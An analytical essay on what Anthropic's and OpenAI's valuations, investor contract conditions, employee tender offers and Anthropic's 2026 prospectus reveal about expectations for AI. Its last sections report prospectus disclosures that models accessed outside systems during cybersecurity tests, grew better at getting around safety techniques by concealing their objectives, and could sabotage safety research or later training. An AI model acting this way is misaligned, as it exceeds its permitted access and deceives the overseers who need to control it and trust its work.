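Revenue measures what customers paid for models already on sale, while investors pay for what a company may do next. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about 20 times its annualized revenue, so most of the price must have reflected expectations about its future. But outsiders can't easily tell what those expectations were, and the headline figure may not be a good estimate of the company's worth.

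### Better shares for newer investors

A headline valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, but the newest shares are usually preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack.

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated the fair value of 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It used a model to value each class of shares based on its terms in legal filings. The reported valuations were 48% above fair value on average, and 14 were more than 100% above it.

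About 30% of the companies had promised their recent investors that they would be paid before all other investors, 24% had let them veto a stock market listing at a low price, and 15% had guaranteed them a return if the company listed. Gornall and Strebulaev found that common shares, which have none of these protections, were overvalued by 56%. Nearly half of the companies (65 of 135) were really worth less than $1 billion.

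Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, with the right to get that money back before anyone else is paid. The headline valuation is $1 billion. If the company is equally likely to end up worth $1.5 billion or $50 million, the investor will receive either $150 million or the whole $50 million. That averages $100 million, so the price was fair. But the company is worth only $775 million on average, so the headline valuation is 29% too high. The other nine tenths of the shares are worth $675 million on average, not the $900 million that the headline valuation implies.

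If Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was too high by the average of 48%, the company was worth about $650 billion. The overstatement was probably smaller, because a right to be repaid first matters only if the company might collapse, and a lab can refuse to grant the strongest protections when investors are competing for its shares. OpenAI's contract with Amazon refers to adjustments that would protect holders of OpenAI's newest preferred shares if it later issued shares on dilutive terms, but the details are in another document. Preferred shares usually become common shares when a company lists, so Anthropic's price in November should be largely free of this overstatement.

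A private valuation also reflects the opinions of only a few buyers. Anyone who thought Anthropic's price was too high in May could decline to buy but had no practical way to bet against it, so the price was set by optimistic investors.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Amazon was buying Anthropic shares at a valuation of $350 billion, before counting the new money, although other investors had offered to invest at valuations above $800 billion. Days later, Google agreed to invest $10 billion at the same $350 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

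At an $800 billion valuation, the shares the two companies got for $15 billion would have cost about $34 billion. Anthropic may have accepted less because it needed their computing power. In the deal with Amazon, it also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, as The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported. Rights the two investors already had may also explain the low price.

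These two investments total $15 billion, the same amount that Anthropic counted in its $65 billion May round as earlier promises from cloud companies. If this is the same money, nearly a quarter of that round was invested at less than half the headline price.

Amazon paid OpenAI the same price per share as the other new investors, with no such discount. But according to Axios' *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (2026), OpenAI agreed to spend $138 billion on Amazon's chips and hardware over eight years, almost three times the $50 billion that Amazon invested. If Amazon kept a fifth of that spending as profit, it would earn back more than half of its investment even if the shares became worthless. It could therefore afford to pay more for the shares than an investor with nothing to sell to OpenAI.

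A strategic investor can also gain when others pay a high price. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s stock pops on roaring cloud growth and soaring AI demand* (2026) reported that Amazon earned $5.75 a share in the second quarter of 2026, when analysts had expected $1.82, mainly because of a $53 billion gain from the higher value of its stake in Anthropic. Amazon had not sold any of that stake.

### What a price implies about AI

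Even a perfectly fair price would reveal little about how capable investors expect AI to become. Suppose that Anthropic will either grow like a very successful ordinary company, in which case it is worth $500 billion today, or help bring about a transformative outcome in which AI does much of the economy's work, in which case it is worth $10 trillion. If investors pay the average of the two, weighted by probability, then

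probability of the transformative outcome = (price − ordinary value) / (transformative value − ordinary value)

At a price of $965 billion, this is 465/9,500, or about 5%. But both values are guesses, and other reasonable guesses give very different results.

| Ordinary value | Transformative value of $5tn | $10tn | $50tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | 16% | 8% | 1.5% |
| $500bn | 10% | 5% | 0.9% |
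| $800bn | 4% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The highest probability in the table is nearly 50 times the lowest, although the price is the same throughout. If the special rights of preferred shares made the price 48% too high, the original 5% probability falls to 1.6%.

Timing matters just as much. If investors want a return of 15% a year, a company that will be worth $10 trillion in three years is worth $6.6 trillion today, and one that will be worth $10 trillion in ten years is worth $2.5 trillion. With an ordinary value of $500 billion, the implied probability is 8% if the transformative outcome is three years away and 24% if it is ten years away. Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether investors expect an unlikely breakthrough soon or a much more likely one later.

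Shareholders also care only about the gains they will receive. If several labs build equally good systems and compete on price, AI could transform the economy while most of the benefit goes to customers. A government might also tax the profits heavily or take control of the company. So a low implied probability could come from doubts about profits, even among investors who expect very capable AI.

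Anthropic planned to show prospective investors an estimate of more than $30 trillion for the total revenue available in the markets it could serve, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in ChannelNews' *Anthropic Bets Big on AI With $30 Trillion Revenue Opportunity*. At ten times revenue, a company would be worth $10 trillion with about 3% of that market and $45 trillion with 15%. The estimate is a theoretical maximum, so it doesn't help an investor decide which of these to use as the transformative value.

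Several kinds of evidence would narrow the range. An investor's written forecast would show what the investor assumed about ordinary growth. Now that Anthropic is listed, traders may be able to buy options that pay out only if its shares rise to several times their current price. The price of such an option depends mostly on the chance of an extreme outcome. Most options expire within about three years, though, so their prices would depend little on the chance of later breakthroughs. Outsiders could also watch how the shares move after technical news that has no immediate effect on sales.

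### Coatue's forecast for Anthropic

In January 2026, the investment firm Coatue showed prospective investors slides with a forecast for Anthropic, and an anonymous source leaked them to the journalist Eric Newcomer. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) reported that Coatue expected revenue to grow from $18 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2031. Coatue expected EBITDA, which is profit before interest, taxes and the falling value of equipment and other assets, to reach $48 billion in 2031. Multiplying that by about 41 gave a valuation of $1.995 trillion in 2030.

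Coatue's forecasts for 2026 were far too low, even though it had an incentive to forecast high numbers. It was trying to attract money, and in February Anthropic named it as one of the two lead investors in the round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

| | Coatue's forecast in January 2026 | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $18bn | $33.2bn in the first nine months |
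| Annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $30bn | Reached by April |
| Profit in 2026 | EBITDA loss of $14bn | Operating loss of about $1.3bn in the first nine months |
| Valuation | $1.995tn in 2030 | About $1.5tn at the listing |

The $18 billion is also the top of the range that Anthropic had reportedly forecast for 2026, so Coatue may have used the company's number. In that case, the two forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence.

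The most interesting assumption is how quickly growth would slow. Revenue would have to grow by an average of 62% a year to go from $18 billion to $200 billion in five years. Coatue also expected annualized revenue of $224 billion in 2031. If that was the figure for the end of the year, it was only 12% above revenue for the full year, which implies that growth would have slowed to about 25% a year by then.

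This is an optimistic forecast for an ordinary technology company. Coatue wrote in *Our Partnership with Anthropic* that its comparison companies had grown 1.6-fold a year on average when they were the size Anthropic had reached, which is almost exactly the average rate in Coatue's slides. The same article credited Claude with "accelerating its own development", but the leaked figures show no sign of growth speeding up as a result.

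On Coatue's numbers, Anthropic's price is also weak evidence that investors expected a transformative outcome. At a required return of 15% a year, and ignoring any new shares, the forecast value of $1.995 trillion at the end of 2030 was worth about $1.05 trillion in May 2026. An investor who believed the forecast could therefore have paid $965 billion without expecting a transformative outcome. At a required return of 20%, the forecast was worth about $865 billion, and the implied probability of a $10 trillion outcome was only 1%.

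The November price doesn't require one either. Coatue's 2030 valuation was about ten times its revenue forecast for the following year. At that multiple, a $1.5 trillion valuation in November 2026 would require revenue of $150 billion in 2027, a little more than double the third quarter's pace. That growth would be fast, but much slower than Anthropic's had been.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

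An investor's conditions can be more informative than the price, because the parties have to name an event and often a deadline. Amazon's investment in OpenAI seemed an especially good example. While the companies were still negotiating, *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, by Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, reported that the money could depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached AGI.

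The two companies signed the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), on February 27. Amazon had to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares if OpenAI prepared to list, or within five business days of being told of a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon blacked out that event's definition in the public copy, so readers can confirm the condition about a listing but not the one about AGI.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* took this as a sign that AGI was not the hidden event. But his remark is compatible with the original report, because a payment due when AGI is reached would not stop the deal.

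Whatever the hidden event was, the contract also let Amazon buy the shares at any time before a listing, at a fixed price of about $688 a share, the same as in February. The conditions therefore determined when Amazon had to pay, but it could pay sooner, so the $35 billion is less like a warranty than it first appeared.

The fixed price also makes it hard to infer Amazon's beliefs from an AGI condition. If AGI raised OpenAI's value from $852 billion to $10 trillion, Amazon would be paying $35 billion for shares worth around $400 billion, and would hardly need a contract to make it buy them. The obligation would matter mainly if Amazon doubted that OpenAI had built AGI, or if OpenAI needed the cash within days. The listing condition shifted more risk to Amazon, which would have had to pay $688 a share even if public investors were offering less.

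Amazon's obligation would have ended on December 31, 2028, but this deadline doesn't mean that either company expected AGI by then, since a listing alone would have met the condition. When it announced the deal, Amazon said it expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months", which fits plans for a listing better than a forecast of AGI.

In the end, Amazon paid although neither event had happened. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, and that the company gave no reason. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, Microsoft had considered suing over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, and Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract in April. The payment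 was therefore probably a commercial decision, not a sign of a secret breakthrough.

Amazon also had a simpler reason to pay. By November, investors were buying into OpenAI at almost one and a half times its March valuation, which made Amazon's $35 billion of shares worth about $50 billion on paper.

### AGI as a profit target

OpenAI and Microsoft had a much older agreement that depended on AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is too vague for a contract, because the two companies could disagree about whether OpenAI had met it, and Microsoft's rights to the technology depended on the answer.

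A 2023 agreement added a financial test for AGI. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, which The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that the systems would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

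The $100 billion figure came from a limit on what those investors could earn, and nobody seems to have chosen it as a measure of intelligence. A company could make that much by selling a modest product to a billion people. In Coatue's forecast, Anthropic would earn nearly half that amount in 2031 alone while growing at an ordinary rate. A lab could also build a system that outperforms people at most work and still lose money because it is expensive to run.

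The test makes more sense as a way to share risk. Microsoft had paid for much of OpenAI's computing power and stood to lose its rights once OpenAI reached AGI, so it needed protection against OpenAI declaring AGI too early. The profit test prevented OpenAI from ending those rights until its technology could earn enough to repay the early investors. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the test would probably have protected Microsoft for years. Neither company needed a particular view about when AGI would arrive to agree to it.

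In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the role of the expert panel added the previous October were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft announced an amendment that capped OpenAI's total payments and made them independent of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

One possible reason is that AGI had begun to seem close. A vague clause does little harm while AGI is remote, but becomes dangerous when billions of dollars could soon depend on a panel's opinion. Another possible reason is commercial. OpenAI wanted to sell its models through Amazon and prepare for a listing, and public investors would dislike a major contract that could change without much warning. The commercial explanation is better supported, because the same amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive license and cleared the way for Amazon's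 money.

### Milestones for Anthropic

Anthropic's agreements with its cloud partners also contain conditions, but these apparently don't concern AGI. Amazon said in April 2026 that it would invest up to $20 billion more, "tied to certain commercial milestones". That phrase suggests targets for revenue or cloud use, which Anthropic could meet without a technical breakthrough.

Some of the money seems to have arrived quickly. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by the end of April, and 张 put the total at $18 billion three months later. The extra $5 billion may mean that Anthropic had met a milestone, which would fit its rapid revenue growth, but Amazon sometimes pays before it has to, as it did with OpenAI.

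Google's condition is vaguer. Bloomberg reports that Google will invest another $30 billion if Anthropic meets "performance targets", which could refer to sales, computing capacity or the models themselves. If Google can still buy at April's valuation of $350 billion, meeting those targets would require Anthropic to sell shares at less than a quarter of their November price.

Nvidia's payments to OpenAI appear to depend only on dates. Nvidia and SoftBank each planned to invest $30 billion in three installments over the year, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Such a schedule may reflect when OpenAI needed cash or when the investors would have it.

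Outsiders can infer a company's beliefs from a milestone only if they know what the company gave up by accepting it. Suppose Google had offered Anthropic a choice between $20 billion with no conditions and $30 billion that depended on meeting the targets. If Anthropic chose the $30 billion and cared only about how much it could expect to raise, it must have thought it had at least a two-thirds chance of meeting the targets. If the targets concerned future models and had a deadline, that choice would be unusually good evidence of what the company expected to achieve technically. Neither company has disclosed such an offer.

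## Employee share sales

AI labs have repeatedly let employees sell shares through tender offers. Employees who choose not to sell are betting on the lab's future, and some of them have used unreleased models, so the amounts sold might reveal what insiders think of those models.

### How a tender offer works

The company first finds buyers and agrees on a price with them. It can use the price from a funding round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use the pre-money valuation it was then discussing with new investors. The company can also negotiate a separate price. A March 2025 funding round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but by that autumn outside investors were buying its employees' shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

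The company then decides who may sell and how much. OpenAI opened its 2025 offer to current and former employees with at least two years of service and excluded investors, according to Fortune (2025). Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* that Anthropic required only one year of service in 2026. OpenAI also capped each person's sales at $30 million, three times its previous limit.

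Eligible staff have until a deadline to choose how many shares to offer. Federal rules require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. OpenAI's 2025 offer ran until the end of September and was due to be completed in October, according to Channelchek's *OpenAI Expands Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500B Valuation*. If staff offer more shares than the buyers want, the buyers usually take the same fraction of each seller's offered shares. If staff offer too few, some buyers get less than they asked for.

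Sellers normally receive a document with the price, terms and deadline, and often some financial information. The rules for private companies do not specify what the document must contain, but the ban on misleading statements applies. Outside buyers get whatever information they can negotiate, and the company has less reason to persuade them than in a funding round because the money goes to its employees.

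### Accounts for employees

Employees may also receive company accounts under a separate rule, Rule 701, which lets a private company pay staff in shares without registering them with the SEC. A company that sells more than $10 million of shares this way in 12 months must give the recipients extra documents. According to the law firm Cooley GO, these include a summary of the share plan and a description of the investment's risks. The company must also provide financial statements no more than 180 days old. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a foreign company effectively has to produce accounts every quarter to stay within that limit.

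A frontier lab could pass $10 million by hiring one person, since Meta was offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. The SEC enforces the rule. National Law Review's *Rule 701 Registration Exemption Eased for Private Issuers, But Beware* (2018) reported that the SEC had fined a private company for not giving its staff the documents.

When the company must provide the documents depends on the kind of grant. For stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, it must provide them a reasonable time before the employee uses the option. For restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, it must provide them before the grant, according to Epstein Becker Green, another law firm. A new employee could therefore read a lab's accounts before owning any shares.

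Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed, far more than the handful of major investors who would receive accounts under a standard contract. Not every employee may get the documents, because a company can avoid Rule 701 for some grants by using another exemption. Those who do get them learn about revenue, costs and risks, but the rule does not entitle them to information about models. Disclosure under the rule may help explain why labs' accounts leak, although no leaked figure has been traced to it.

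### Why keeping shares might mean something

Keeping shares is risky for an employee whose salary already depends on the same company. Suppose all her wealth is in shares that will either double or halve in price, and that each doubling of wealth matters equally to her, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $10 million to $20 million. If the price doubles with probability p, she does best by keeping a fraction 3p − 1 of her shares.

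If p is one third, the shares are worth their price on average, and she should sell them all. If p is one half, the average gain is 25%, and she should keep half. She should keep everything only if p is at least two thirds, which makes the average gain at least 50%. An employee who keeps most of her shares must therefore be quite optimistic, like the founder with a large stake in Leland and Pyle's model.

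But her optimism may have nothing to do with an unreleased model. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to join an AI lab. Employees may also keep their shares because they like their employer or worry that selling looks disloyal. Those who expect a stock market listing can wait and sell then.

Personal finances also affect whether employees sell. Someone who wants a house may sell despite expecting the price to rise, while someone who sold enough in the last offer may skip this one. Tax can discourage selling, because a sale creates a tax bill. It can also encourage selling, because employees may owe tax on shares before they can sell any, as *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) notes, and then they need cash to pay it.

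Charitable plans are just as ambiguous. Seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), and the company matches some employees' donations. A donor might sell shares and give away the cash, or keep the shares to donate them directly. The wealth adviser Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026) suggests that staff consider donation matching, tax and how much of their wealth depends on the company. It does not mention the quality of the next model, but an adviser would probably not know about that.

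### OpenAI's sales

By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight employee share sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion, according to a report by The Information that Wilson relayed.

In November 2023, Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion when the company's board dismissed Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or not at that price. Best of AI reported that the sale was back on track after Altman returned, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of shares. The quality of OpenAI's models had not changed in those few days, but the sellers were worried about who would run the company and who would stay.

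OpenAI's October 2025 sale is the best documented. Staff sold $6.6 billion of shares out of an authorized $10.3 billion, or 64%, according to Newsio (2025). The $10.3 billion limit applied to the whole sale, and individual caps may have kept staff from reaching it, so they did not necessarily refuse to sell the other 36%. If the caps let eligible employees sell only $7 billion, for example, they sold nearly everything they were allowed to. Staff also sold more than the $6 billion OpenAI had originally planned.

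Parameter reported that more than 600 people sold shares and that about 75 of them sold the full $30 million allowed. Those 75 account for $2.25 billion, about a third of the total, and the others sold an average of roughly $8 million. The cap affected only about one seller in eight, but those sellers had large holdings and might have sold much more without it. The reports do not include the number of eligible employees who sold nothing, which would be more useful for judging confidence.

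In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). In earlier sales it had brought in outside investors. The purchase could be a sign of confidence, since OpenAI knows at least as much about its models as the sellers do. But it was also preparing for a possible listing and had an interest in keeping its staff content. The report gives no figure for how much employees could have sold.

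### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic first bought back employee shares in May 2025, after a funding round that valued it at $58 billion before the new investment. In a much larger offer in February 2026, outside investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but employees sold less than that.

The exact amount is not public, but Wilson's figures suggest an upper limit. The Information estimated that early employees and investors at the two labs had sold $14 billion of shares in five years. Subtracting OpenAI's $9 billion leaves less than $5 billion for both of Anthropic's sales, including anything its early investors sold. *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that some buyers got all the shares they wanted and others only part, and attributes the shortfall to employees' optimism ahead of a listing.

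This is the strongest case for thinking that staff acted on knowledge of an unreleased model. Anthropic announced Mythos in early April, around the time the sale ended, so some employees probably knew about it when they decided whether to sell.

However, they also had a simpler reason to keep their shares, since anyone who followed the company's sales could see that the offer price was out of date. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $19 billion in March and more than $30 billion in April, while the offer price stayed the same. The February post-money valuation of $380 billion was 27 times annualized revenue in February but less than 13 times in April. Outsiders also wanted the shares, and Fortune (2026) described a "feeding frenzy" among buyers of existing shares in May.

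Anthropic's listing in November gave staff a much larger opportunity to sell. Directors other than the founders, officers, and current and former employees and consultants could together sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion, more than four times the most that buyers had wanted to purchase in February. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts employees' total holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

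Outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the 315 million shares these people sold. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but most of those could have come from people who had just bought them in the offering. More shares become available in batches from December 15, so staff who kept theirs in November may have been waiting to sell later.

### Did the holders know something?

People who kept their shares in each of these sales could soon value them at a much higher price. The multiples below are approximate and, where the figures permit, allow for the new money raised in funding rounds.

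| Sale | Valuation | Amount sold | Next comparison | Later price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planned for late 2023 | $86bn | Up to $1bn planned | October 2024 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, sale to SoftBank, 2025 | $300bn | $1bn | October 2025 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $58bn pre-money | Not reported | September 2025 | Nearly 3 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500bn | $6.6bn | March 2026 | 1.5 |
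| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | $350bn pre-money | Less than the $5bn to $6bn sought | May 2026 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852bn | About $7bn | November 2026 | 1.5 |

Because the price rose after every sale, this doesn't show whether employees who kept their shares had inside information. An employee who kept shares because he forgot the deadline would have done as well as a colleague who had tested the next model. Testing the inference would require some cases in which the price fell, to see whether employees had sold more beforehand.

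The sale to SoftBank is weak evidence against the inference. Employees sold $1 billion of shares at a $300 billion valuation, and talks about a sale at $500 billion started before the year ended. Even if staff in general could predict what their shares would soon be worth, these sellers either could not or badly needed the cash.

Anthropic's shares fell 21% in their first days of trading, from $111.50 at the open to $88.30 by November 20. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the first day of trading. An employee who sold at the open seems to have timed the sale well, but may only have been lucky with the market.

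### What participation figures could show

Labs could make the inference much easier to test by publishing how much each group of employees sold as a share of what it was allowed to sell. Outsiders could then compare researchers who work on unreleased models with sales staff and former employees in the same offer. All of them face the same price and market, so a general rise in AI shares could not explain a difference between them.

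Suppose researchers sold 20% of the shares they were allowed to sell and everyone else sold 60%. That gap of 40 percentage points would not prove much by itself, because the researchers might be richer or more loyal. But if the gap had been only 10 points in the previous offer, something must have changed, and a promising new model would be one plausible cause. Outsiders could then check whether the gap tended to widen before an unusually good model. Each lab makes only a few offers, so outsiders would need years to learn much.

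Insider trading law would still make the results harder to interpret. An employee who knows that an important model has failed may break the law by selling shares to someone who does not know, but keeping them is legal. Researchers could therefore sell few shares either because they know very good news or because they know bad news that they cannot legally trade on.

Labs also have little reason to publish such figures, since rivals would study them and buyers might back out of an offer if they saw that researchers were eager to sell. A stock market listing only partly solves this, because directors and officers of a listed American company must report their trades publicly, but most of the researchers who train its models do not have to.

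## Prospectuses and the filings of listed partners

A company that lists on a stock exchange has to disclose a great deal in its prospectus, which its rivals can also read. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, but a supplier had disclosed part of Anthropic's business in a filing months earlier.

### From confidential draft to first trade

Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on June 1 under an SEC rule that allows only a bare notice at this stage. SEC staff read such drafts and send questions, and the company revises the text in reply. The SEC usually publishes this correspondence, but no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. Anthropic's correspondence could therefore appear as early as the second half of December, and would show whether the SEC asked about its models.

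According to Parekh, much of the draft's main financial data came out beforehand through leaked drafts and an Anthropic investor day.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public 21 weeks after the confidential draft, on October 26. According to its cover, the information was "not complete and may be changed". The price and third-quarter revenue were blank, although Anthropic had already shown investors a figure for that revenue. Some readers suspected the company of hiding a slow quarter. Mowshowitz thought that unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and a prospectus has to meet a high standard.

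Anthropic added the missing information through amendments. It planned to set the price on November 18 and start trading the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The public therefore had a little over three weeks to study a document that the SEC had been reviewing for almost five months.

### What the rules ask for

SEC rules require a company to describe its business, its main risks and how it will use the money it raises. It must also provide audited accounts, discuss trends that it knows could affect its results, and disclose lawsuits and its executives' pay. It attaches its most important contracts as exhibits, though it can black out some details.

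One rule comes close to covering unreleased models: a company must describe the status of its work on new products if investors need this to understand the business. But a lab could probably comply by writing that it is training more capable models, and no rule requires it to disclose their test results.

Companies face greater legal risks in an IPO than in a private round. Buyers can sue over a false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them, and they can sue if it leaves out something the rules require. Listed companies have legal protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but this protection does not cover IPOs. That helps explain why prospectuses contain far fewer forecasts than pitch decks.

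Anthropic's new shareholders cannot easily vote for more openness. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors, although Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Cloud companies and other strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so their access to information depends on their contracts.

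In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) wrote that the filing shows who can pause a model's release and advised investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

### The size of the compute commitments

Anthropic's prospectus gave more new information about compute than about any other kind of progress. In September, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted more than $180 billion in compute commitments that the company had announced. Mowshowitz and Parekh both counted roughly $800 billion in the prospectus, which was filed in October.

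The table compares the commitments that the research firm InterCapital listed in June with those in the filing. The later figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud come from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), the Broadcom figure from Parekh, and the SpaceX figure from Forlini.

| Supplier | InterCapital's list, June 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100bn | $110bn |
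| Google's cloud | No dollar figure | $114.5bn |
| Google chips leased through Broadcom | No dollar figure | About $161bn |
| SpaceX | Up to $45bn | Up to $120.5bn |
| Microsoft | Not listed | $44.9bn |

Anthropic had described its Amazon deal fairly accurately. The surprises were the deals with Google and Broadcom, which it had announced in gigawatts, and the growth of the SpaceX deal. These five rows add up to about $551 billion, so if the $800 billion total is right, around $250 billion must come from other agreements.

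Some of this money is more certain than the rest. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that an amended filing shows Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver that capacity, so a late data center also delays payment.

An amendment on November 10 put Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for compute, and gave a rough schedule. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's obligations are about 1.8 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate of compute spending. If the 2030 total includes that first year, obligations then average about $117 billion a year through 2030.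 Anthropic can buy more, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

The schedule is also a clue to how fast Anthropic expects to grow. In December 2025, Amodei said the company plans its compute around a weak growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, it would need about $240 billion of revenue a year to support $117 billion of obligations. In January, Coatue forecast revenue of only $200 billion for 2031.

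If Anthropic kept to Amodei's rule, its pessimistic scenario is therefore more optimistic than the forecast one of its main investors was showing to others. But Anthropic could also be relying on new investment, spending a larger share of revenue on compute, or its right to cancel some of the contracts.

### What the contracts add

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the exhibits that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, probably the "performance targets" that Bloomberg reported in April. Google can therefore withhold the money if sales are poor, and the targets are weak evidence about what either company expects AI to be able to do.

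Broadcom is lending Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent chips. The interest rate is 9%, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. A debt at that rate grows by 54% in five years, which suggests Anthropic is willing to pay a lot to get chips early.

The prospectus also described a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will find sites and power and run data centers for Anthropic alone. One reason is that its cloud suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic warned that they may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, and use what they learn in their own strategies. The FTC had found something similar in the partnerships it studied. Anthropic Direct could reduce what the cloud companies see, although Google and Amazon are helping to finance it.

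Public accounts also help rivals. Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's newly published profit margins when it sets its own prices. In the earlier model, this is part of L, the harm from disclosure, and a company that wants to list has to accept it.

### AI that does Anthropic's research

Mowshowitz regards "closing the loop", or having AI take over the work of improving AI, as the core of the business plan in the prospectus. The prospectus also lists it among the risks. Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, and the subjects it named include recursive self-improvement, another term for the same process.

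*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) contains the passage most directly relevant to current progress. Anthropic wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warned that a model with harmful tendencies could undermine that work, or introduce weaknesses into the company's systems and the training of later models.

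Investors had already read in Coatue's document that Claude was accelerating its own development. Anthropic was now making the claim in a document it could be sued over, so it is unlikely to have made the claim up. But the wording is too vague to test, because "large" could mean 40% of the code or 95%, and even 95% would not show how much faster the research goes. An investor who believes this process will decide which lab wins would most want to know how long a typical research project takes with and without the models.

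Mowshowitz also read the prospectus for signs that Anthropic might slow down. He concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would carry out the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did.

### Incidents and a delayed training run

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had accessed outside systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). These incidents are probably the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had made public between July and September. Anthropic had already called the models' behavior misaligned in its September assessment. Investors who followed the company's publications would have learned little more from the prospectus.

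Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. If that ability does decline, the company's future safety results will deserve less confidence, even if they look just as good.

The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new frontier base model while it improved its defenses against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

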